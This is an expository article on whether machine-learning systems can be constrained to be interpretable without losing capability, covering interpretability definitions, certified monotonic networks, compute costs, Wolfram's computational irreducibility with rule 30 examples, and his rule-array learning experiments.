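# Whether machine learning could be constrained to be understandable without losing its capabilities

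## What it would mean to constrain a learned system to be understandable

Machine learning makes software by adjusting a general-purpose mathematical function until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the steps the finished program follows, and for the largest programs, such as the language models behind chatbots, nobody can yet fully explain them. An interpretability constraint is a restriction that engineers place on a learned program's form or training so that people can understand the result. Researchers disagree about how much such constraints must reduce a program's abilities.

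Researchers disagree about whether a learned system has to be opaque to be capable. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), argues that trained systems succeed by using computations that have no shortcut, and that requiring them to be understandable would probably have ruled out the field's successes. Others think opacity comes from how people habitually build models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and thinks it has kept many researchers from even trying to build an interpretable model. Her case rests mainly on tables of meaningful facts, such as criminal records and credit histories. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen,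 Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, a company that builds such models, make a similar claim about language models. They argue that ordinary training doesn't require a model's internal parts to mean something to a person, so there is little reason to expect that they will.

Some of this disagreement is about the word "interpretability". Zachary Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that it had no agreed technical meaning, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls it ill-defined.

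### Networks, training and compute

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple activation function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, a neuron in a loan-scoring network might receive 2 for an applicant's income and 3 for the applicant's debts, with weights of 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1. The total is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the neuron outputs 0. If the debts were 1, the total would be 1 and the neuron would output 1.

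Engineers stack neurons in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the one before as its inputs. Computing the network's output from its input is called a forward pass. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. Wolfram's opening example needs about a hundred of them to reproduce one simple curve, while language models have billions. Anyone who has the parameters could redo every calculation by hand, but after a few billion multiplications they would probably have no better idea of why the network produced that answer.

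Training sets the parameters. It usually starts from random values and changes them in small steps, each meant to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the examples. For a language model the examples are text, cut into words and word fragments called tokens, and the task is usually to predict the next token. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x^i \mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1}),$$

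the average, over N positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.30 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. At one in five it would be 1.61.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, roughly six per parameter per token. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 1.35 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.5 × 10²² operations. Madsen and colleagues, whose formula also counts other parts of the calculation, put the total at 7.6 × 10²².

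Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text, and its layers update these lists, partly through attention, which brings in information from other positions. At the end, it turns a list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A feature is a pattern in these internal numbers that goes with something a person would recognise, such as "this text is inside quotation marks". In a dense network, where nearly all connections are in use, single neurons often don't correspond to features.

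A circuit is the small part of a network that does one identifiable task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced one in a small OpenAI model of Python code. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single marks from double ones, and a later attention step carries that information to where the string has to close. A chain of thought, by contrast, is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. People can read it, but nothing in standard training requires the text to reflect the computation that produced the answer.

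### Four senses of "understandable"

Someone who asks for an understandable system may want to read the whole model, predict what it will do without running it, identify which parts cause which behaviour, or check that it meets a specification (a precise statement of what its outputs must or must not do). A lender's scorecard with five lines of points allows all four, which is perhaps why people so rarely distinguish between them. Other ways of deciding on loans allow some but not others.

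Reading the whole model is close to what Lipton calls simulatability, which means that a person can work through every calculation in a reasonable time. This depends more on the model's size than on its type. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to take in than a compact neural network. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) also connects interpretability to size, likening it to the length of a model's description. Suppose that the lender uses a tree of yes-or-no questions, twenty deep. Fully grown, it has 1,048,576 end points, too many for anyone to read. Yet the causes of each decision are still plain, because a clerk can follow one applicant down the tree in twenty steps and name the answer that led to the refusal.

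Someone can predict a model's decisions without being able to read the model, or the reverse. A broker who has watched thousands of a lender's decisions may forecast nearly all of the next ones while knowing nothing about the model. Conversely, a lender could apply a one-line rule ten thousand times over to the digits of the application number and approve the loan if the result is even. The rule is easy to read, but for some rules of this kind, which are the subject of Wolfram's argument, there may be no way to learn the outcome except to carry out all ten thousand steps.

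Claims about causes can be tested. Madsen and colleagues ask that an explanation predict, before anyone alters the model, how much the output will change when a given part is altered, and that the real change match the prediction within a stated tolerance. If the lender says that an applicant's debts lowered the score by 12 points, then resetting the debts to a neutral value should raise it by about 12 points. The network's response to that neutral value may be meaningless if it was never trained on applications with the debts missing, so they also require that training cover such cases. They say explicitly that passing these tests does not make the whole model understandable. How much of a model can be explained part by part seems to depend on how it was trained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero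 weights can be explained one at a time in transformers trained with most connections set to zero, and that the same is not true of dense models.

A system can meet a specification and still be opaque in every other respect. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a network on about half a million real loans to predict default from 28 inputs. They required that the predicted risk never rise when income, credit score or length of employment increases, and never fall when the number of bankruptcies or the debt-to-income ratio increases. This property is called monotonicity, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that regulation imposes it in credit scoring.

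The proof exploits the fact that a ReLU neuron is either on or off. Treat each neuron as a switch with the value 0 or 1, and in a two-layer network the slope of the output with respect to income becomes a sum of weight products over the neurons that are on. An optimisation program then searches the combinations of switches for the worst slope that any possible applicant could produce. If even the worst slope has the right sign, the rule holds for everyone, including applicants who appear in no dataset. (For deeper networks Liu and colleagues check two layers at a time.)

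The finished loan network has 8,502 parameters and is right 65.2% of the time, slightly better than the other monotonic methods tested. Certification did not make its weights easier to read. In one of the certified networks, 42,972 of 100,000 paths from the restricted inputs to the output carry a negative product of weights, so inspecting the signs would give no reason to expect the network to be monotonic. Graphs cannot replace the proof either. In a network trained on criminal reoffending without the proof step, the plot for each input alone looked correct, but changing several inputs together violated monotonicity.

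Checking is also limited by the need for a mathematical requirement and by the size of the network. Someone must first write the requirement in mathematical form, which is easy for "more income never hurts" and hard to imagine for "gives sound advice". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems whose largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. The vision transformer problem set uses models of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which its designers kept shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify.

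### Built in, or explained afterwards

A lender that has an accurate but unreadable network can keep it unchanged and use a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model made after training. One method fits a simpler model to the network's decisions, and another measures which inputs affect the score. Lipton says the advantage is that the network loses no predictive power.

Rudin objects that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. If a simple model matched the network on every applicant, the lender could use it instead of the network. If it matches on only 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the network's decisions on the other 10%. A simple model can also predict the outputs well but give the wrong reasons for them. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores,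 found that race mattered in that model, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

This objection has most force against stand-in models. Other post-hoc methods intervene on a network's internal parts and watch the output, which gives much better evidence about causes. However, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) argues that their findings are so fine-grained that they are hard to assemble into an account of the model's overall behaviour. The survey also distinguishes built-in from post-hoc interpretability. Interpretability is built in when the understandable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. The points on a scorecard meet this test, but ProPublica's linear model does not, because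 rewriting it would not change any COMPAS score.

Rudin describes a spectrum of built-in constraints, from those that make a model fully transparent to light ones such as monotonicity. The network of Liu and colleagues was trained under such a light constraint throughout and was still unreadable, so "constrained to be understandable" means little unless the writer specifies in which sense.

If every attempt to explain one network failed, that would not prove that every equally capable network is hard to understand. And proof that an understandable one exists would not show that training could find it without great expense, or at all.

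### Three measures of the cost

Researchers measure the downside of interpretability in three ways. The most familiar is the drop in the share of correct answers. This drop can be close to zero on loan data. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) uses 23 inputs that each already meant something to a person, and observes that most algorithms perform almost alike on data of that sort. Raw text and images lack such inputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which advocates interpretable models and denies any general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, grants that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be extremely small.

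For language models, researchers more often report the increase in loss, or how many times more training compute a constrained model needs to match an unconstrained one. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI report that their models with few connections need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability.

Converting a gap in loss into compute requires a curve that relates the two. Madsen and colleagues find that the best loss an ordinary transformer can reach falls roughly as compute to the power −0.060, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 4%. Suppose that a constrained model follows an equally steep curve and its loss is 0.1 nats above the target. It needs about 1.7 times the compute to reach a target of 3.0 nats, and about 2.3 times to reach a target of 2.0. Closing the same gap therefore takes a larger multiple of compute as models improve.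 The estimate also depends on the shape of the curve. When Madsen and colleagues extrapolated from small models to Steerling-8B, a plain power law predicted a loss of 2.25, a curve that levels off at a floor predicted 2.61, and the measured value was 2.72. If a constrained model has a floor above the target loss, no amount of compute will close the gap.

Loss does not determine accuracy either. On a question with two possible answers, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both get the question right, but their losses on it are 0.67 and 0.01 nats. A constraint could therefore raise the loss considerably without changing the test score. It could also worsen the model's predictions on exactly the questions in the test.

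Each of the three figures also depends on the comparison behind it. Steerling-8B comes within roughly 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had 2 to 16 times more training compute. That is a respectable result, but the gap combines the effect of the constraint with the effect of less training, so it doesn't measure either one alone. The compute figure covers the training run but leaves out the work of labelling more than a trillion tokens of text with human concepts, which had to happen before this kind of training could begin.

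## Computational irreducibility and how to tell whether a process has a shortcut

Wolfram's argument about machine learning depends on the claim that some processes have no shortcut. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method finds its outcome substantially faster than running it step by step, and computationally reducible if such a method exists. His usual examples are cellular automata, which anyone can run by hand on squared paper.

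A cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells with a fixed rule for producing the next row. In the simplest kind, a cell's new colour depends only on its old colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbers them from 0 to 255.

### Rule 90 and rule 30

Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and white otherwise. If black is 1 and white is 0, each new cell is the sum of its two neighbours modulo 2. A single black cell gives the rows 1, 101, 10001 and 1010101. Every second cell in these rows is always white, and without those cells the pattern is Pascal's triangle with its odd numbers coloured black. If the rows and the remaining cells are numbered from zero, cell k from the left in row t is black exactly when the binomial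 coefficient C(t,k) is odd.

Filling in Pascal's triangle down to row 1000 takes about half a million additions, but the binary digits of t and k give the answer almost at once. If only odd and even matter, (1+x)² equals 1+x², because the middle term, 2x, is even. Squaring again gives (1+x)⁴ = 1+x⁴, and so on for every power of two. Since 1000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8,

$$(1+x)^{1000} \equiv (1+x^{512})(1+x^{256})(1+x^{128})(1+x^{64})(1+x^{32})(1+x^{8}) \pmod 2.$$

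C(1000,k) is the coefficient of x^k on the left, so it is odd exactly when k is a sum of some of the six exponents on the right. Site 8 is therefore black and site 16 is white. This method compares ten binary digits instead of computing a thousand rows, and its advantage grows quickly with the number of rows. Wolfram points out in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that predicting a million steps of a nested pattern takes only 20 steps, because a million has 20 binary digits.

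Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for rule 30. Each new cell is p + q + r + qr, again reduced to odd or even, where p, q and r are the old values of the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour. Starting from a single black cell, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111, where 1 is black. The left side of the pattern soon settles into stripes, but the column below the starting cell looks random. Its first billion cells include 500,025,038 black ones.

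Finding the n-th cell of that column by running the rule takes about n² updates. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $10,000 for a proof of whether the effort must grow at least in proportion to n. He knew of no method whose number of steps grows as a lower power of n than n², although he expected some saving to be possible. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page on a personal research site, listed the question as open in October 2026.

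A rule's form gives little indication of whether it has a shortcut. Removing the product qr from rule 30 gives rule 150, which has one. In the column next to the centre of rule 150's pattern, the colour at row n depends only on whether n, in binary, ends in an odd or even number of zeros.

### Wolfram's definition and the principle behind it

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram calls a system irreducible when predicting it takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". He contrasts this with a single idealised planet orbiting a star, where an astronomer can use a formula to find the planet's position on any future date without tracing the motion in between. He says "almost" because it is always possible to write a rule that performs two steps of an automaton at once, though such a rule is more complicated and may save no work.

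Wolfram expects irreducibility to be common because of his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes "that are not obviously simple" are computations "of equivalent sophistication". The principle builds on the idea of a universal system, which can carry out any computation given a suitable starting state. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal. Under this rule, a cell turns white if it and its two neighbours were all black, if all three were white, or if only the left neighbour was black. Otherwise it turns black.

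Wolfram argues that nothing can systematically outrun a universal system. If some machine could, the universal system could imitate it, and the machine would have to outrun an imitation of itself. Imitation takes extra time, so the argument needs a limit on the delay. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives one for Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other with only a logarithmic slowdown, so nobody can speed up the universal machine by more than a factor of about log² n.

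That theorem concerns a machine that must handle every possible input. It leaves open whether any particular run, such as rule 30 from one black cell, has a shortcut. Wolfram acknowledges that proving rule 30 universal, which nobody has done, would not settle the question about its centre column. The principle fills this gap only with the assertion that complicated-looking systems do sophisticated computation even from simple starting states. The critical essay *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence* observes that the book never expresses the principle formally, but grants that the Church–Turing thesis, the standard claim about what any computer can compute, is also stated only in words.

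### Attempts at a precise definition

Until the 1990s, people assumed that finding the n-th digit of π required computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to skip them, but Wolfram notes that the work still grows at least in proportion to n. So skipping a process's intermediate states might not save any effort, and a definition of irreducibility has to address both whether states can be skipped and whether effort can be saved.

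Zwirn and Delahaye tried several definitions of irreducibility before settling on one. An early definition required the Kolmogorov complexity of the n-th row (the length of the shortest program that produces it) to exceed that of the number n by a fixed amount. But they found that obviously predictable automata could satisfy it, such as one that adds a black cell at each end of the row at every step. Another definition required the shortest program for each row to take a long time to run. That fails for processes that output a single yes or no, since a trivial program can print either answer. It also allows a different program for each n, whereas a useful shortcut is one program that works for every n.

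Zwirn and Delahaye settled on a definition that calls a process irreducible if every program that computes its n-th state follows roughly the same path as the process. The program must produce a series of intermediate results, one for each earlier state, and a fixed second program must be able to convert each result into the true state quickly. *Explaining Emergence* (2023), which restates the definition, limits each conversion to a constant times T(n)/n steps, where T(n) is the time that the most efficient step-by-step simulation takes. For rule 30, T(n) grows as n², so a conversion may take time proportional to n, roughly the time needed to write out the row. Without such a limit, the second program could compute the state from scratch. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that if a process is irreducible in this sense, no program reaches its n-th state faster than simulation does.

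All this assumes that a most efficient simulation exists, but work in the theory of computation in the mid-1960s showed that some computations can be sped up endlessly. The definition also depends on the type of computer. A Turing machine with one tape needs about n² steps to check whether a string of n letters is a palindrome, while a machine with two tapes needs about n. Changing the machine can therefore save as many steps as a shortcut that reduced rule 30 from n² steps to n. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work suggesting that irreducibility also depends on how people represent the problem. *Explaining Emergence* still describes rule 110, one of the standard cases, as a candidate that nobody has rigorously shown to be irreducible.

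Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has a partial result about rule 110: Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting it is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of the input's length. This means that if a computer with many processors could predict n steps of rule 110 in time that grows only as a power of log n, it could solve every problem in P that quickly. Most complexity theorists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it. Even if they are right, the result applies only to the hardest starting rows, and an ordinary program might still reduce the running time from n² to, say, n^1.5.

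In saying that irreducible computations exist, Wolfram seems only to have renamed something complexity theory already covers. The time hierarchy theorem, which dates from the 1960s, establishes that some functions can be computed in n² log² n steps but not in n². But its proof constructs those functions specially, whereas Wolfram claims that simple rules chosen more or less at random are often irreducible. Neither the theorem nor anything else has established that so far.

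### Pockets of reducibility

An irreducible process can still have features that are easy to predict. Wolfram calls these pockets of reducibility, and in *Can AI Solve Science?* he argues that every irreducible system has infinitely many of them and that scientists mostly work within them.

Rule 30 has a shortcut along its right edge. The outermost cell is always black, and the rule then makes the cell just inside it change colour at every step. That cell is black in odd rows and white in even ones, so we know it is white in row one million without computing that row. Every diagonal parallel to this edge repeats with a period that is a power of two, but the periods grow with distance from the edge. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, the 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows, and the centre column moves one diagonal further from the edge with each row.

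Coarse-graining is a more general way to look for pockets. We group cells into blocks, replace each block with one large cell, and look for a simple rule that exactly describes how the large cells change. Rule 146 is an example that can be worked by hand. Under this rule, a cell turns black if it and both neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. We can divide the row into blocks of three and colour a block black only if all three of its cells are black.

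Three adjacent cells can all turn black in one step only if the five cells above them were all black, because the other ways to make a cell black force a white cell next to it or two places away. A block of three cells is all black only if, three steps earlier, all nine cells in that block and its two neighbours were black. So the blocks in every third row follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both neighbours were black. Rule 128 is trivial to predict because black regions shrink by one cell at each end with every step.

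This shortcut discards nearly everything of interest. A white block can stand for any of seven patterns. A block is black after five coarse steps only if 33 consecutive cells started black. The chance of that in a random row is about one in 8.6 billion, so the forecast is almost always "not all black" and almost always correct.

In 2004, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld published a search for such simplifications across all 256 rules. They found one for 240 of them, including rule 110, which is universal, so a universal system can still be predictable at a coarser scale. Rule 30 was among the 16 they could not simplify. It may have no coarse description of this kind, or the search may have missed one because it covered only small blocks.

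### Chaos, randomness and other neighbouring ideas

Irreducibility is different from chaos, though people often confuse them. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they dominate the outcome. As Wolfram distinguishes them, chaos prevents prediction by people who know the starting state only approximately, while irreducibility makes prediction slow even for people who know it exactly. A system can be chaotic and still have a shortcut. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly doubles it, discarding the whole-number part each time. Any error in the starting number doubles at every step. But in binary, doubling moves the digits one place to the left, so anyone who has all the digits can find the result of a million steps by skipping the first million.

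A sequence can look random and still have a shortcut. Writing the whole numbers one after another gives 123456789101112…, in which every block of digits of a given length appears equally often in the long run. Yet simple arithmetic gives any digit directly. For example, the numbers with one to five digits take up the first 488,889 places, which leaves 511,111 to reach the millionth. Those places hold 85,185 complete six-digit numbers and one more digit, so the millionth digit is the first digit of 185,185, which is 1.

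A question is undecidable if no program answers every instance of it correctly. The standard example is whether a given program will ever stop. Questions about irreducible processes can still be decidable. For example, Wolfram's software has already computed the billionth cell of rule 30's centre column, but we don't know whether it could have been done with less computation.

NP-hardness concerns problems in which finding a solution seems much harder than checking one. Running a cellular automaton forward for n steps from a row of n cells takes about n² updates, which complexity theorists count as easy. Running it backwards, to find a starting row that leads to a given later row, can be far harder. A program may have to search through 2ⁿ candidates, and for some automata this inverse problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.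 Wolfram suspects that almost every system that looks complex has a nearly exponential gap in difficulty between the two directions. Irreducibility in his sense applies to the easy, forward direction, so a process can be irreducible and still take little computation to run.

Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length and ignores how long it takes to run. For a string s and a universal machine U it is

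$$K(s) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = s\},$$

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p. Choosing another universal machine changes the value by at most a constant. The first billion cells of rule 30's centre column have very low complexity, because a program to print them needs only the one-line rule, a loop and the number one billion, which has 30 binary digits. As far as anyone knows, it also needs a great deal of time. A record of a billion fair coin tosses is the opposite case. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by even ten binary digits, so the shortest program for the record is almost certainly about as long as the record itself, but it merely has to print what it contains.

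### What failed searches are worth

People usually presume that a process is irreducible because they have looked for a shortcut and not found one. Wolfram ran statistical tests on rule 30's centre column and tried to train a neural network to predict it, and neither revealed any usable regularity. He strongly suspects that the rule is irreducible, but proving it would require ruling out every possible faster program. Wolfram notes that most of the lower bounds mathematicians have proved are very weak. Often they show only that a program needs about log n steps to read the digits of n.

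An exhaustive search can rule out shortcuts among small programs. Wolfram checked all of the roughly 4 billion Turing machines with four internal states and two symbols and found none that sped up certain slow computations by machines of the same size. Larger machines might still be faster. For example, for two of the three-state machines he studied, a four-state machine could produce the same output in a fixed number of steps.

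In October 2026 the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a presumption that experts had examined far more closely, turned out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each mentioning three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, justified such hypotheses by noting that more than 50 years of effort had barely improved on brute force.

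OpenAI then announced an algorithm whose running time, as Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\, 2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

for n variables and m conditions. The exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero, so no fixed c works. It shrinks extremely slowly, however. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the ratio would still be 0.97 for a million variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis independently. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, with no human input. Both companies produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, could point to a simpler refutation a month later.

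Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, published a note in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that he had drafted two years earlier on why people believed the hypothesis. His main reason was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, which he described as worth noting but not mathematical evidence. He had another reason for the belief that P differs from NP: a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP. He knew of no comparably strong theorem supporting the Exponential Time Hypothesis or two other presumed bounds that were disproved in the same month. A fourth conjecture that he favoured, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true, however.

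The hypothesis concerned the worst case of a search among exponentially many candidates. Irreducibility is a different claim, about one process running forward from a given state, so refuting the hypothesis gives no method for predicting rule 30. The refutation also doesn't carry over to all search problems, since, as Computational Complexity explains, the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

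The conjectured bound for 3SUM is closer to the rule 30 case than the others that were disproved. The problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and experts widely believed that the running time had to grow essentially as n². Anthropic's algorithm takes time proportional to n^1.9992. If the constant factors were equal, that would save less than 2% on a list of a billion numbers, so the belief was false but nearly right. A similar saving on rule 30 would hardly affect Wolfram's claim, because he already expects that someone can improve on n². A method that took only log n steps would refute him. The failure to find one is some evidence that it doesn't exist, but probably weaker evidence than complexity theorists had for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because far fewer people have looked.

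## Wolfram's experiments and the argument he draws from them

In August 2024 Wolfram applied the idea of irreducibility to machine learning. The inside of a trained neural network is hard even to draw, so he looked for the simplest systems that could still learn. Most of these minimal models are grids of black and white cells in which every step of the computation is visible.

He reached them by simplifying an ordinary network of about a hundred parameters that had learned a step-like function with the values 0 and 1. A network could still learn the function when he arranged its neurons in a mesh, with each receiving input from at most two others. Rounding the weights to a limited set of values also did little harm, and he then removed the weights entirely.

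### Learning by single random changes

In an ordinary cellular automaton, every cell follows the same rule at every step. In a rule array, each position in the grid has its own rule, taken from a short list. The arrangement of rules serves the same purpose as the weights in a neural network, although Wolfram calls this "a fairly extreme idealization".

Wolfram's first rule array mixes rule 4 and rule 146. Under rule 4, a cell is black only if it was already black and both its neighbours were white, so a single black cell stays in place forever. Rule 146, the earlier example of coarse-graining, makes a single black cell spread. A grid of 50 rows and 50 columns can combine the two rules in 2²⁵⁰⁰ ways. He wanted a combination in which the pattern from one black cell survives for exactly 50 steps and then vanishes.

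The training procedure picks one position at random, switches its rule and runs the array again. If the lifetime has moved further from 50, the procedure undoes the switch. Otherwise it keeps the switch, even if the lifetime hasn't changed, and tries another. Switches that don't affect the lifetime accumulate for long stretches, and then one more makes it jump. The procedure easily produced arrays with a lifetime of exactly 50.

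Wolfram had already succeeded with an even simpler system, a cellular automaton with three colours. Its rule has 27 entries, one for each way of colouring a cell and its two neighbours. To find a rule whose pattern lasts exactly 40 steps, he started from one that produces only white cells, changed one random entry at a time, and rejected the changes that took the lifetime further from 40. He found several different rules that work.

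He then replaced rules 4 and 146 with the logical operations AND and XOR. In this version, each cell has two parents in the row above. AND makes the cell black if both parents are black, and XOR makes it black if exactly one is. In one run with a target lifetime of 30, the procedure tried 1,705 switches, of which 780 contributed to the final array.

To teach an array the step-like function, Wolfram represented the input x by the position of a black cell in the top row, and the answer by the position of the black cell that comes out at the bottom. The loss was the total distance between the array's answers and the right ones over all the training examples. After 50,000 random changes the array came close to the function, and other runs with different random changes nearly always succeeded too. A network whose connections either pass on a signal or flip it, and whose nodes output the majority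 value of their inputs, learned the function perfectly in 1,000 steps.

He also trained And and Xor arrays to compute logical functions of three inputs. Both operations give white when both parents are white, so no such array can compute the half of the 256 possible functions that turn an all-white input into a black output. For the other 128, Wolfram searched systematically for the smallest arrays, and the hardest functions seem to need 15 cells. Training by random changes also seemed always to produce a working array, though in the example he compares, it was larger than the smallest one.

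### Solutions without a visible mechanism

An engineer can solve the 50-step task with almost no effort by filling the grid with rule 4 and putting a single rule 146 in the black cell's column at the step where the pattern should end. Rule 4 keeps the black cell in place until then. Rule 146 turns a black cell white when both its neighbours are white, so the last black cell disappears at that step.

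Random changes don't normally find this solution. Most of the arrays they produced for the task had complicated patterns that died at the right moment for no reason Wolfram could identify. Some were simple and took only a few switches, but he saw no sharp division between these and the rest in how their lifetimes improved during training. Different runs solved the same task in very different ways. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around instead of making bricks to fit, so that the only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is which stones were available.

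The array that had learned the step-like function was equally hard to describe from the outside. Wolfram ran it on every possible top row, including rows with many black cells, which had not appeared in its training. The most common outcome was an all-white bottom row, followed by the two correct-looking answers, 0 and 1, and then by both at once. He could find no simple description of which top rows led to which outcome, and small changes to a row seemed to have random effects.

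### The argument

Wolfram concludes that what he saw in the arrays is typical of machine learning in general. His argument against constraining it to be understandable has three premises:

1. A system is understandable only if its computation is reducible.
2. Training finds and uses irreducible computations.
3. Reducible substitutes that work equally well are not available to training.

Therefore, a requirement that learned systems be understandable would probably have prevented the successes that machine learning has had.

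Wolfram uses "understandable" to mean more than being able to follow the steps. Anyone can trace a rule array cell by cell, but he thinks we lack a "global human-level explanation" of why those steps lead to the right answer. He also ties understanding to guarantees, arguing that people who want to know in advance what a system will do have to build it to be reducible, and that it then can't use the full power of computation.

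Wolfram bases his claim that training uses irreducible computations on how the arrays look and on his general principle that systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple are usually irreducible. He hedges the claim, writing that training ends up using "what we can expect to be" irreducible processes.

Wolfram has two reasons for doubting that training could do as well with reducible computations. First, very simple programs produce such a variety of complex behaviour that some of it will happen to fit almost any goal, and a search confined to orderly programs would have much less to choose from. Second, he thinks irreducibility helps the search. Random single changes could easily have led to arrays that no further change would improve. He thinks this seldom happened because irreducibility makes the effects of changes practically random, so that some change nearly always allows further improvement.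 If he is right, an interpretability constraint would remove good solutions and make the remaining ones harder to reach.

Wolfram concedes that none of this was obvious in advance, and that there might have been reducible ways to solve the problems people care about. From his experiments, he concludes only that success under the constraint "seems unlikely". He adds that putting strong guardrails on language models to make them more predictable typically seems to reduce their power substantially, but he offers no measurements of this.

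### What Wolfram exempts

Wolfram expects some features of trained systems to have simple explanations, since every irreducible system has pockets of reducibility. He compares this to a gas, whose molecules move in very complicated ways although the gas as a whole obeys simple laws. The smooth fall in large networks' loss during training may be a regularity of this sort. But he doubts that it reveals much about how a network processes information, just as an EEG trace can be regular without showing what someone is thinking. A science of machine learning would need pockets that coincide with something people can measure and care about, which he doesn't rule out.

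He also thinks machine learning is bad at tasks that are themselves irreducible. Using some irreducible computation inside a system is fairly easy because many different computations would work, but reproducing a particular one is much harder because every step has to be right. He trained a tiny discrete transformer on a sine wave, and it continued the wave far beyond its training data. When he trained it on a more complicated curve defined by a formula, it produced plausible but wrong continuations.

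This weakens the argument. If machine learning succeeds mainly at what Wolfram calls "human-like tasks" and fails at irreducible ones, then the tasks it succeeds at may well have reducible solutions. The fact that training used irreducible computations for them wouldn't show that those computations were necessary. The argument then depends on whether training could have found the reducible solutions, and Wolfram's own experiments provide some evidence about that.

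### Testing the argument on his own arrays

Wolfram built two understandable arrays by hand, for the functions that give a cell's new colour under rule 30 and rule 110. In the notation used earlier for rule 30, these are

$$\text{rule 30: } p+q+r+qr \qquad\qquad \text{rule 110: } q+r+qr+pqr,$$

where p, q and r again stand for the left neighbour, the cell and the right neighbour. Addition reduced to odd or even is Xor, and multiplication is And. To compute rule 30, someone can therefore apply And to q and r, and then use Xor three times to combine the result with p, q and r. Wolfram drew this as a diagram and converted the diagram into a rule array. With the diagram as a guide, he says, one can readily see what the array is doing.

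The hand-built arrays are considerably larger than the smallest possible ones, and larger than those found through random changes. They would be larger still if Wolfram had included the cells needed to copy each input to every place that uses it. They are larger partly because a signal in a rule array can only move between neighbouring cells, so an orderly layout uses cells just to carry values around. Wolfram observes the same thing in sorting networks, which put numbers in order through a fixed series of comparisons. The designs that people can follow tend to be much bigger than the best ones.

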